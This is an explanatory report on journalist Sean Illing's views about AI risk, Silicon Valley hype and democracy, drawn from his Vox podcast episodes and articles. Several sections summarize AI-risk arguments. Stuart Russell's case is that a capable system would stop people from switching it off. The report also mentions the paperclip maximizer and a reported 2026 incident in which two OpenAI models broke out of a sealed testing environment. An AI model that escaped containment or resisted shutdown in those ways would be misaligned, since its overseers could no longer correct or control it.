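# Sean Illing's views on AI risk, hype and technological change

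## Who is Sean Illing, and which statements count as his own view?

Sean Illing is an American journalist with a doctorate in political theory. He writes for the news site Vox and has for years hosted *The Gray Area*, its interview podcast on philosophy, politics and culture. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the show's regular subjects, and Illing has made most of his comments on it while interviewing guests. This makes his own opinions harder to establish than a columnist's, because an interviewer spends much of his time drawing out what other people think.

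### Career and current role

Illing comes from Biloxi, Mississippi, and served as a paramedic in the US Air Force from 2002 to 2005. He completed his doctorate at Louisiana State University in 2014; Tulane's speaker page, *Sean Illing*, lists the field as political theory. He taught politics and philosophy as an adjunct at Louisiana State and at Loyola University New Orleans, and moved into journalism when permanent academic posts proved scarce. He freelanced for outlets such as *Salon* and *Slate* before joining Vox in 2016 to write interviews. He and Zac Gershberg wrote *The Paradox of Democracy* (2022), a book about free speech, media and persuasion.

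Illing used to teach political theory, where a lecturer has to make the most persuasive case for thinkers as different as Hobbes and Marx. A host with that training can sound as if he holds a view he is only explaining, which makes it harder to tell what Illing himself believes.

The podcast began before Illing joined it. It was once the journalist Ezra Klein's show, and Vox's feed for *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* still has "theezrakleinshow" in its web address. The show was later renamed *Vox Conversations*, and then given its present name. Lawfare's biography page, *Sean Illing*, lists him as host of *Vox Conversations* and co-author of the book, so the podcast probably still had that name around 2022.

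Illing reads a scripted opening monologue, then talks with a guest about one question or topic. Many guests have a new book out. New episodes used to come out on Mondays; by spring 2026 Vox was releasing them on Mondays and Fridays, and Illing's own ran from about 37 to 57 minutes. Other people have sometimes hosted since at least early 2024, when the Vox writer Sigal Samuel stood in for him.

Illing's role in late 2026 is unclear. In July, his publisher's page, Chicago Reference's *Sean Illing*, still listed him as a senior writer at Vox and host of the podcast *The Gray Area*. He interviewed the philosopher Ian Bogost in mid-August, according to the summer listing of Vox's *The Gray Area*. But he hosted none of the 16 episodes in two autumn listings, Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* (28 September to 12 October) and Vox's *The Gray Area* (16 October to 23 November). Christine Emba,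 Miles Bryan, Jonquilyn Hill and Sally Herships hosted 14 of them, and the other two came from other Vox podcasts.

Neither listing gives a reason for his absence. Vox was still calling Herships a "guest host" on 23 November, which is weak evidence that nobody has formally taken over. Illing may be on leave, or he may have left. Over the same summer, Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, bought Vox and the Vox Media Podcast Network, announcing on 9 July that the purchase was complete. The episode listings do not connect the sale with his absence, and any link would be a guess.

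### The terms of the debate

Arguments about AI risk rely on a small vocabulary, and people often use the words loosely.

*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. A disaster that killed millions but left survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. *AI doom* is the stronger claim that advanced AI will probably kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. *Technical alignment* is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend.

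These ideas are easy to confuse. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% takes existential risk seriously but rejects doom. Someone else may expect superintelligence within a decade and expect alignment research to succeed. A system that is perfectly aligned in the technical sense would still do harm if the person giving it orders wanted harm done. So when an interviewer sounds alarmed about AI, the first thing to establish is what alarms him. He can worry about automated weapons, or about lonely people confiding in chatbots, without believing that humanity will probably die out.

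*Hype* means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. A person can think the industry exaggerates wildly and still think the technology is dangerous.

### What counts as Illing's own view

Illing's signed articles and opening monologues are the best evidence of what he thinks. His assertions in conversation come next, then his questions, and last, episode titles and his choice of guests.

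Illing's signed articles and the scripts he reads before a guest speaks rank highest because he has had time to choose his words and has no one in front of him to flatter or provoke. Not every sentence in a script states his own view, though. Introductions also summarize the guest's book, and a line that begins "my guest argues" is reporting. The same is true of the short introduction above a printed interview. The headline is weaker evidence than the text below it, since editors at most news outlets help write headlines.

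When Illing says "I think", "I worry that" or "I don't buy that" in conversation, it is fair to treat the claim as his own view. But people speak less carefully than they write. They sometimes overstate a point to get a reaction, soften it out of courtesy, or take it back two minutes later, so a claim made in an interview needs to be read in the context of the whole exchange. Responses such as "right" and "sure" don't count as agreement, because hosts use them to show that they are listening.

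Most mistakes about Illing's views come from reading his questions as opinions. An interviewer's job includes putting the other side's case. If a guest predicts that AI will wipe out humanity, a competent host asks why anyone should treat this as more than science fiction. If the next guest calls the fear a fantasy, the same host asks why so many AI researchers share it. Quoted alone, the first question makes him look like a sceptic and the second a believer, when he may be neither.

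A question can also rest on an assumption that the speaker has adopted only for the sake of the conversation. A host can ask an economist "How should we prepare for a world without work?" because the economist expects such a world, even if the host doesn't.

Illing's questions are partial evidence of his own views. A point is more likely to be his if he presses it on guests who disagree with each other, and keeps pressing it after they have answered. If his objections change direction with each guest, he is probably just doing his job as an interviewer.

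Printed interviews need extra care because they are not transcripts. Ghodsee (2018), in *Thanks to Sean Illing at Vox.com*, recalled talking with Illing on the phone for an hour and praised him for condensing the conversation into "something short and readable". This is ordinary practice, but a printed question may be tidier and blunter than the one he asked, without its hedges or second thoughts. A recording is the better source where one exists.

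Guests and titles come last because they depend on so many considerations besides Illing's views. Authors are available when they and their publishers have a new book to promote. Producers also work on the show with Illing. An invitation shows only that the people making the show thought the subject worth most of an hour.

Episode descriptions also belong at this level, although they can read like statements of opinion. For example, Vox wrote that Illing and Sigal Samuel discuss "why artificial intelligence is a dangerous thing to worship" in their summer 2026 episode. The word "why" implies that the danger is real. Illing may well agree, but the sentence is unsigned promotional copy.

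Illing works mainly by asking questions, so this standard, which discounts questions, excludes much of what he has said publicly about AI. A long run of his questions does show which problems he keeps returning to and which he drops. That evidence about his attention can support a reading of his views based on firmer statements, but it cannot replace those statements.

### A worked example: Fareed Zakaria, spring 2024

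In April 2024 Illing interviewed the CNN host Fareed Zakaria about Zakaria's book *Age of Revolutions* on Vox Media's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*. The short episode description opens with the question of whether the present could be one of the most revolutionary periods in human history. It then presents the thesis that AI and the global backlash against liberal democracy are converging and together are "upending political orders around the world".

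A careless reader could conclude that Illing believes this thesis. It appears on his show's page, and the episode's title, "Fareed Zakaria on our revolutionary moment", treats the revolution as a fact. Illing had also co-written a book on democracy and media, so one would expect him to say that technology unsettles democratic politics.

The description attributes the thesis to Zakaria and doesn't include Illing's own view of it. Zakaria "believes" that the period is revolutionary and "argues" that AI and the backlash are overturning political orders. Illing appears only as the person Zakaria "joins" to "talk about" how the present compares with earlier revolutions. The description therefore supports only the claims that Illing hosted the conversation, that Zakaria holds the thesis, and that the two of them discussed it.

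For the thesis to count as his own view, Illing would have to assert it. He could do that by saying in the opening monologue that he thinks AI is helping to overturn political orders. Plainly agreeing with the thesis during the interview would also count, though as slightly weaker evidence. A signed article making the same argument would count as evidence of what he thought on the date he wrote it. Asking Zakaria whether AI will prove more disruptive than the printing press, or speaking warmly about the book, would not be enough.

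Illing might also agree with only part of the thesis, and misattribution does the most damage in that case. He could accept that liberal democracy faces a worldwide backlash but doubt that AI has much to do with it. Or he could think AI will eventually transform politics but deny that it is doing so now. If he endorsed one part of the thesis in conversation, only that part would count as his own view.

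### His AI episodes, and the gaps in the record

Vox lists Illing as the host of the following AI episodes. Where the table gives no exact day, the date is inferred from the episode's position in a listing.

| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Tyler Austin Harper | Panic about AI compared with past panics |
| Early 2024, probably | Meghan O'Gieblyn | AI and what it means to be human |
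| April 2024 | Fareed Zakaria | AI, the democratic backlash and past revolutions |
| 16 March 2026 | Michael Pollan | Consciousness, with AI as a side topic |
| 27 March 2026 | Kelsey Piper | Whether recent AI progress is hype or a turning point |
| 20 April 2026 | Katrina Manson | The Pentagon's use of AI in war |
| About June 2026 | Sigal Samuel | People who want AI to succeed humanity |
| About July 2026 | Charlie Warzel | AI-generated content and the artificial internet |

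The exact dates come from Vox Media's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, a guide to the spring 2026 episodes. The O'Gieblyn date is the least certain because Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* lists the episode directly above Harper's but gives no date for it.

The table is far from complete. It has nothing from 2022, 2023 or 2025, and it omits at least one well-known earlier conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A gap therefore isn't evidence that Illing had lost interest in the subject.

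Other people conducted the interviews in several AI episodes on the same feed. In the summer of 2026, Miles Bryan interviewed Jasmine Sun about the public's turn against AI and Ryan Broderick about Google's move to AI-generated answers. Christine Emba spoke to Kevin Roose on 26 October about the race to build superintelligence. The podcast's title still includes Illing's name, so it would be easy to credit him with questions that Bryan or Emba asked.

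Reruns can also make Illing's statements look more recent than they are. In April 2026, Vox reran a November 2024 interview with the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, and in August it reran an interview from November 2022. Anyone tracing how Illing's opinions have changed has to date his words by the original broadcast.

Vox's *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* listed 764 episodes in May 2026 and 805 by 12 October. Those totals go back to 2016 and include Klein's years, guest hosts and borrowed episodes, so Illing's share is a good deal smaller. For most episodes, the public listings give only a title and a paragraph of description, which identify the guest and subject but don't establish Illing's opinion. He also has a Substack newsletter, and Reletter's *Sean Illing*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists 21 free issues. Anything he wrote there about AI would carry the same weight as his signed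 articles, and a full account of his views would have to include it.

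## How seriously does he take the prediction that AI could destroy humanity?

Illing takes the possibility seriously but does not endorse the prediction. His clearest statement of this position, in an early 2024 Vox article headed "Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?", amounts to "who knows". He thinks nobody can tell whether the people who expect AI to destroy humanity are nearer the truth than those who expect it to bring about a utopia. He has no known published estimate of the odds.

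### Stuart Russell and the six-month pause

In September 2023, a few months before that article, Illing interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for an episode called "Should we press pause on AI?" Russell told the World Economic Forum that year that he had worked on AI for about 48 years. He thinks people in his own field could lose control of the AI they are building.

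Stuart Russell's argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* starts from how engineers normally build AI. They give a system an objective and leave it to find the means. But people can't write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out. With a weak system this hardly matters, because someone notices the mistake and switches the machine off. A system more capable than its operators would find means they hadn't thought of. It would also have a reason to stop them from interfering, since it can't reach its objective once it is off. The machine doesn't have to be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Greater competence makes the problem worse, so Russell wants researchers to solve it before such systems exist. He proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore accept correction.

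In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Russell thought many people had misread it. In remarks that Sharma (2025) quotes, he denies that it would ban AI research. He says companies had developed a powerful technology, but "we haven't developed the regulation to go along with it". Governments move slowly, he argues, and a pause on stronger models would let them catch up. By the time Illing's interview came out, the six months were almost over and no leading lab had paused.

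Without the recording, it is hard to establish how much of this Illing accepted. The episode's title is a question, and the public material names the guest and topic but doesn't give Illing's answer. He may have agreed on air that governments needed more time, or pressed Russell on whether a pause could work.

Even if Illing had supported the pause outright, that would not have meant he expected AI to destroy humanity. Russell defends the letter on the grounds that regulation lags behind the technology, and someone who worries mainly about fraud, propaganda or lost jobs could sign it for the same reason.

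### Tyler Austin Harper and the extinction panic

The evidence from early 2024 is much better. The interview in the Vox article was also released as a 50-minute podcast episode, Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics*, on 26 February 2024. Illing's guest was Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar who taught environmental studies at Bates College and had just written about the subject for the *New York Times*. The article appears under Illing's name, so readers could easily credit him with Harper's theory.

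Harper uses *extinction panic* to mean a period when reasonable fears about technology grow into fatalism about human survival. People in such a panic have begun to treat the end as settled, instead of looking for ways to prevent it as a worried person would. Harper also says that these panics start among elites, meaning people with education, money or power, and not among the general public.

One of his comparisons is with the 1920s. The First World War had just killed millions with shells, machine guns and gas. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, artificial workers kill almost all humans. In 1924 Winston Churchill published the essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?".

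Illing says the people panicking in the 1920s don't look so crazy in retrospect. That is nearly the opposite of the lesson people usually draw from this sort of history, which they cite to reassure others that earlier generations also feared the end and it didn't come. Within about 25 years, the world had gone through a second and deadlier war that ended with two atomic bombings. Those who predicted extinction were wrong, but they were right that new weapons could cause a catastrophe on a scale nobody had seen. The fears of the 1920s concerned different technologies, so Illing's remark isn't evidence that AI doom is more likely, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a fear merely because people have had a similar one before.

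Illing also criticizes how polarized the debate is. In the version that Vox published, he describes a debate in which AI "will either destroy humanity or spawn utopia" and "there doesn't seem to be much space for anything in between". He states this as his own view before asking Harper whether the polarization is surprising.

Illing's complaint about a missing middle ground fits the loudest voices better than it fits the whole debate. His Vox colleague Sigal Samuel describes a different pair of stories in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. One is the doomers' story. In the other, AI is a normal technology, a big deal in the way electricity and the internet were, and society adapts to it with the help of safety research and the right regulations. Samuel compares the two stories to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. The "normal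 technology" story is the middle ground Illing was looking for, and it has serious defenders.

Illing also thinks that talk of an AI apocalypse resembles religion. Some believers expect the world to end, others expect salvation, and a small group is sure it has seen what is coming. The comparison describes how people talk, but it doesn't settle whether they are right, since scientists who warned about very real nuclear missiles could also sound like prophets.

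### Existential risk and longtermism

Harper told Illing that when people in Silicon Valley call AI an existential risk, they may mean "our human potential being curtailed in some way" rather than that AI could kill everyone. Harper thinks this leads into "wacky territory" very quickly.

The wider meaning of "existential risk" comes largely from *longtermism*, the view that protecting the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks, because most of the people who will ever live may not exist yet. Suppose the future could hold 10^16 lives, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million. By this reasoning, a tiny change in a small probability can outweigh almost any good a charity could do today. Longtermists also count a future in which humanity survives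 but never spreads or flourishes as an enormous loss, so they can call something an existential risk even if nobody dies.

Crary (2023) objects to this reasoning in *Radical Philosophy*, arguing that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful social and economic structures unexamined. Crary calls the emphasis on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging", and thinks that even without that emphasis, longtermism would be a poor guide to caring about future people.

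None of Illing's points in the 2024 article depends on longtermism. Someone who cares only about people alive today has plenty of reason to fear extinction, so a reader can accept Crary's criticism and still share Illing's concern.

### The March 2026 episode

Illing returned to the subject on 27 March 2026 in a 36-minute episode called "A brief update on the AI apocalypse". Three days earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had remarked that people had "stopped talking about the end of the world" and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

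His guest was Kelsey Piper, a former Vox journalist who had moved to *The Argument*. According to Vox Media's episode description, they discussed what had changed in AI, why "agents" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) differ from earlier chatbots, the labs' incentives, and what "alignment" means. The real fear, according to the description, is of powerful systems "sliding into everything before we're ready", not of robots like the Terminator.

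The description also presents the debate as stuck between "two lazy positions: total panic or total shrug". This sounds like Illing's complaint from 2024, except that his extremes then were outcomes, destruction and utopia, and here they are attitudes. But the description is unsigned and quotes neither speaker, so the phrase could be Illing's, Piper's or a producer's.

Vox ran a written piece the same day, headlined "We're entering dangerous territory with AI". The summary in AInauten News' *We're entering dangerous territory with AI* (2026) presents Piper as an optimist about technology who stresses the serious risks of agents, and it attributes nothing to Illing. The headline and the description show what the two discussed, but not whether Illing had become more worried since 2024.

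### The alarm of September 2026

Public attention returned suddenly in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, posted a resignation message that spread far beyond the industry. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned from the episode that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Researchers call this estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom, and the circulating figures were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

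Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This forecast is less all-or-nothing than it sounds, because it leaves up to a 90% chance of other outcomes. But it doesn't specify how that 90% divides between utopia and something more ordinary, which is the part of the debate that Illing found empty.

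Fortune counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking Washington to back tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. Their letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed testing environment. The letter that Russell signed in 2023 had asked the labs themselves to stop.

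The September alarm fits badly with Harper's claim that extinction panics belong to elites. It began among researchers, but lawmakers, investors and ordinary people soon took up the question. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people still found AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively feared that it could badly damage or destroy humanity. Much of the public had a better reason than laziness not to worry, namely its own experience of AI.

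Illing has made no known public comment on any of this. He was absent from the podcast's listings from 28 September to late November. It is unclear whether he addressed Coxon's post earlier in September, on the show or in his newsletter. The gap does not show that the alarm left him unmoved.

### Is "who knows" a good answer?

A critic can object that Illing's "who knows" treats doom and utopia as equally plausible without weighing the evidence for either. A doctor who can't tell whether a lump is cancer can still say whether the chance is nearer 2% or 60%, and the patient will act differently in the two cases. Illing gives no such estimate. His answer also fits poorly with his own complaint about all-or-nothing thinking, because if the most likely futures lie between destruction and utopia, it matters less which extreme is nearer the truth.

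In Illing's defence, a person can have good reason to worry about a disaster without being certain it will happen, or even being able to estimate its probability. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Someone who can't rule out a 1% chance should take the risk seriously. Read this way, Illing's uncertainty is a reason for concern, which is consistent with his remark that the worriers of the 1920s were not so crazy.

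This defence is limited, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that nobody can rule out. A worry is worth acting on only if there is some evidence that the danger is more than conceivable, so the agnostic still has to weigh the evidence.

By late 2026 there was more evidence to weigh than when Illing wrote his article. If two OpenAI models did escape their testing environment, as Fortune reported, a leading lab failed to contain its own systems. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent ones. Neither is much evidence that AI will cause extinction, since a model can break out of a test without being able or inclined to kill anyone. Hubinger's 10% is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and other experts reject such forecasts. Jerry Kaplan, for example, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*,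 that the doomers are mistaken and that the real risks are different. "Who knows" is therefore still a fair answer about how AI will turn out in the end, but a poor answer about whether today's developers can fully control what they build, because the reported escape suggests that they can't.

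## What does he say about Silicon Valley and its promises?

Illing's main complaint about Silicon Valley is that a small number of people there are deciding how AI will change everyone else's lives. He made it most directly on 7 April 2025, in the opening monologue of the *Gray Area* episode "The beliefs AI is built on". He doesn't know whether the industry's promises will come true, but he doesn't call AI a fraud, and he is milder about the people selling it than several of his guests.

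### The April 2025 monologue

The monologue begins with two stories that technologists tell about their own work, one in which AI does enormous good and another in which it destroys humanity. Illing says it is unclear whether either story is true. But he argues that change is coming whether people like it or not, and that AI will affect everyone even though very few people have a say in it.

He also mentions Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which offers him help he doesn't want. This seems trivial compared with extinction, but it is a small example of the same complaint. He can ignore the assistant, but Google put it in front of him without asking.

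The complaint applies no matter how good the technology turns out to be. If AI becomes as powerful as its builders expect, a few executives and investors are choosing how fast to develop something that could put millions of people out of work, or worse. If it turns out to be mediocre, companies can still push it into people's email, and employers persuaded by a sales pitch can still replace workers with chatbots that do the job badly.

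Illing's claim that change is coming whether people like it or not makes more sense as a description of his own position. He can't stop Google from adding features to its products, but Google can. The claim would be a problem for his argument only if he meant that the companies had no choice either, because then a bigger say in the change wouldn't be worth much. Believing that change is inevitable also suits the companies, because there is little point in resisting or regulating something that will happen regardless.

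"Very few people have a say" is also a little too strong, because people vote and decide which products to pay for. The journalist Gil Duran, a fierce critic of the industry, introduces *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) by writing that voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 dealt "a crushing blow to Silicon Valley's dreams of eternal dominance". Even if he is right, those voters were choosing among candidates with positions on dozens of subjects. They had no direct control over which models a lab trained or when it released them, which are the decisions that matter most to Illing's argument.

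### Julia Longoria and the beliefs of the builders

Illing's guest that day was Julia Longoria, who created and hosts *Good Robot*, a Vox podcast series about the ideas of the people who fund and build AI. Her reporting helps explain why the same industry tells both stories in his monologue.

Much of the explanation involves *rationalism*, a movement that grew up online among people trying to reason more clearly and correct their own biases. The notes to a *Good Robot* episode that ran on The TED AI Show call Eliezer Yudkowsky its founding father. Yudkowsky started the blog *Less Wrong* and has spent years warning of an AI apocalypse. The notes also credit him with the *paperclip maximizer*, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. With no other goal, it eventually turns everything within reach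 into paperclips, including the people who might have switched it off. Stuart Russell's worry about badly specified objectives is a more sober version of the same idea.

Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, but it also attracted people who wanted to build superintelligence. According to the episode notes, his ideas influenced both Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of the founders of OpenAI. Musk has publicly called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman thinks superintelligence is achievable soon. Someone who believes that such a machine is coming, and that it could be either wonderful or fatal, has a reason to want to build it first and carefully. Doing so can feel like a duty to them, even though it looks like a contradiction or a sales trick to outsiders.

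The same ideas reached journalism. Kelsey Piper discovered rationalism at 15 through Harry Potter fan fiction and later covered AI for Vox. Illing interviewed her about the "AI apocalypse" in March 2026.

All this is Longoria's work, and the episode's description doesn't attribute any opinion of it to Illing. Illing's monologue doesn't rely on it either, because the public would have had just as little say if OpenAI's founders had never read Yudkowsky and had only wanted to get rich. But Longoria adds a reason to think the problem is harder to fix than greed would be. Investors can sometimes be talked out of a bad investment, but someone who thinks the fate of humanity depends on his company is unlikely to let outsiders make the decision.

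### Timnit Gebru and the harms of existing AI

The question of who holds power over AI also came up in an earlier episode of The Gray Area, *Is ethical AI possible?*, probably from around 2023. The guest was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

Google hired Gebru to find problems with AI but kept the power to decide which findings she could publish. She co-led its ethical AI team until December 2020, when, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, Google forced her out after a long disagreement over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was about the risks of large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. These models were already central to Google's business. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal.

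Gebru and Illing discussed power in the AI world, how AI systems can discriminate, and the need for accountability and transparency. Her earlier research shows that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to produce discriminatory results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs got darker-skinned women wrong up to about 35% of the time, and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

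Illing's side of the conversation is much harder to recover. The episode's subtitle, "The biggest problem with AI is humans", fits his later monologue well, but its author isn't named and it could just as easily summarize Gebru's views. It is reasonable to infer that he had been thinking about power and accountability in AI for some time before April 2025, but not that he shared Gebru's conclusions.

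The difference matters because Gebru goes much further than Illing. When Duran interviewed her in November 2026, he asked whether the story of a godlike machine that will save or destroy humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. By Duran's account, Gebru described cult-like behaviour among tech executives and said that AI data centres aren't really necessary. Illing is not known to have said anything similar. His sympathy for the worriers of the 1920s would also be odd if he thought fear of AI was mainly a sales pitch.

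### Does he doubt the technology or the people selling it?

The best written evidence is an article Vox published under Illing's name on the same day as the monologue, The Gray Area's *Will AI become God?* (2025). The article opens, "It's hard to know what to think about AI." Illing finds it easy to imagine chatbots and research assistants making almost everything people do "faster and smarter", and equally easy to imagine the same tools taking people's jobs and upending society.

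In both futures, the tools work well enough to change a great deal, so Illing evidently doesn't think AI is useless. But he doubts that anybody knows which future is coming, and he complains here, as he did in 2024, that people offer only salvation or destruction.

The article introduces an interview with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author. Illing writes that Lanier has argued, "somewhat controversially", that the way people talk about AI is wrong and "intentionally misleading". The second charge is more serious because it accuses somebody of deceiving the public on purpose. Illing attributes it to Lanier and marks it as disputed, so it isn't evidence of Illing's own view.

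Lanier's argument starts with the term "artificial intelligence." He says calling a machine intelligent is an almost metaphysical claim that goes back to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine succeeds by making a person believe it is human. He thinks this is a foolish basis for a science because fooling people accomplishes nothing in itself. He prefers to see AI as a new and sometimes useful form of collaboration between people, rather than as a new being.

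Illing asked Lanier what harm there would be in treating AI as a new being. Lanier conceded that it was a fair question, since people believe all sorts of things and often no harm comes of it. But he argued that technology, unlike pure mathematics, makes sense only if it is for someone. Once engineers start to think of the machine itself as a someone, they can lose sight of the people it was supposed to serve. Illing's question drew out the best part of Lanier's case, but it doesn't show that Illing himself saw no harm.

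Illing comes closer to a criticism of his own in the introduction, where he says he and Lanier talk about "why we need a new business model for the internet", which treats the need as settled. He may have been summarizing Lanier, who has argued for this for years, but he wrote it under his own name and didn't describe it as controversial.

Vox's promotional copy is often sharper about Silicon Valley than Illing is. Vox Media's notes to the Harper interview describe Silicon Valley as "in the middle of an AI frenzy" and promise a discussion of "the most outlandish predictions". The description of his 2026 Gray Area episode with Sigal Samuel, *The people who want AI to replace us*, concerns *successionism*, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful successor. This is a clear case of a few people making plans for everyone else. But neither text is signed, so Illing may not have written them.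 Successionists are also only a faction of the AI world, so the episode is little evidence of what he thinks of an ordinary Google product manager.

Overall, Illing is unsure how far AI will go and distrusts people who sound certain about it. There is little evidence that he thinks the people selling it are dishonest. His complaint is that they have no mandate from the public, which applies as much to a founder who sincerely wants to save the world as to one who is in it for the money.

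### The journalists' dispute of 2025

Illing recorded the monologue while prominent American journalists were arguing over how literally to take the industry's forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. In March 2025 Ezra Klein, the original host of Illing's podcast, said that people from AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive, within two or three years. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote that most people were underestimating what was going on. Casey Newton and *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman also urged outsiders to take AI more seriously.

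Max Read, a technology critic, answered them in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025), two days after Illing's monologue. He argues that "AGI" has no agreed, measurable definition, and that people wrongly imagine it arriving in a single moment. The term also makes money for those who use it, because a company that seems about to transform the economy can raise funds more easily. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time, OpenAI's board could also end the relationship by declaring that AGI had arrived. Read thinks journalists who repeat the term are doing Altman a very large favour.

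Read also distinguishes between several kinds of sceptic that people tend to lump together. Some think the technology doesn't work, and others think it works but will never turn a profit. Illustrators and writers may object because it works well enough to threaten their living. Illing's complaint is closest to theirs, because it doesn't depend on AI failing. Like Klein, he expects large changes, but he shares Read's distance from the industry's way of describing them. He is not known to have commented on the dispute itself.

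The two sides were closer than they seemed on the question of who decides. Read pointed out that Facebook's success depended on whether ordinary users signed up, while AI is aimed at bosses, politicians and investors who hope to cut labour costs. Whether it replaces workers will depend, he said, on "a small handful of people". By December 2025 Klein was saying something similar. In a podcast conversation transcribed on StationLM, he argued that the alignment problem "is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations", ahead of any puzzle about algorithms. Klein, a believer in AGI, and Read, a critic of the whole idea, had both come close to Illing's position, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a forecast.

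People who dismiss the forecasts altogether as empty hype have little reason to fight over who controls the technology. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has left the debate to the right. Illing avoids this mistake by granting at the start that AI will affect everyone.

Read had a personal example of having no say. He had written an article about AI-generated junk for *New York* magazine. Vox Media, which owned the magazine and employed Illing, had a deal to license its articles to OpenAI. Read asked to leave his article out. He told CJR that the company's lawyers said he couldn't, and that they couldn't tell him what OpenAI would use it for. He signed because he needed the money. He guessed that the article was worth between five and fifty dollars to OpenAI.

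Read also wanted someone to explain why the promises about AI deserved more trust than the failed ones about cryptocurrency. By late 2026 there was a strong answer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof showed that AI could do very hard intellectual work. But Illing was unsure whether AI would save or destroy the world, and the proof doesn't settle that or give anyone outside Anthropic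 a vote on what the company builds next. An essay from the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, notes that AI depends on the labour of far more people than its programmers and funders, and asks why they don't all benefit. It also doubts that this reliance on people would comfort a mathematician whose work AI has taken over, any more than knowing that people still built the looms would have comforted a weaver in the 1800s.

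## What does he think new technology does to democracy and human life?

Illing thinks new communication technologies repeatedly unsettle democracies, and he argued this in a book shortly before ChatGPT came out. His later remarks on AI in daily life are strongest on education, where he fears that students who stop writing will also stop thinking. He is not known to have combined these views into a single theory.

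### The argument of *The Paradox of Democracy*

Illing and his co-author Zac Gershberg, who teaches journalism and media studies at Idaho State University, define democracy as first of all an "open communicative culture", in which citizens can speak, publish and try to persuade each other. In their book's introduction, which appears with WBUR's *The paradox* (2022), they call the common view of democracy as a set of institutions, above all elections, narrow rather than wrong. They consider minority rights, the rule of law and peaceful transfers of power part of liberalism, which a democracy may or may not adopt.

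The paradox follows from that definition. If anyone may speak, so may a demagogue, even one who wants to end free speech. Citizens then choose whoever persuades them, and a lie can persuade as well as the truth. A democracy could protect itself by silencing such people in advance, but it would give up the freedom that makes it a democracy. Illing and Gershberg conclude that no one can resolve this tension. They trace it to Athens, where *isegoria* meant citizens' equal right to take part in public debate and *parrhesia* meant the right to say anything to anyone. The Athenian assembly once voted to replace itself with an oligarchy.

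New media make the problem worse because they change who can reach an audience and which styles of persuasion work, and politics adapts more slowly. Television, for example, rewarded politicians who were good at sound bites and looked right on screen. The authors also make the bolder claim that the more widely accessible a society's media are, the more vulnerable it is to demagoguery and spectacle.

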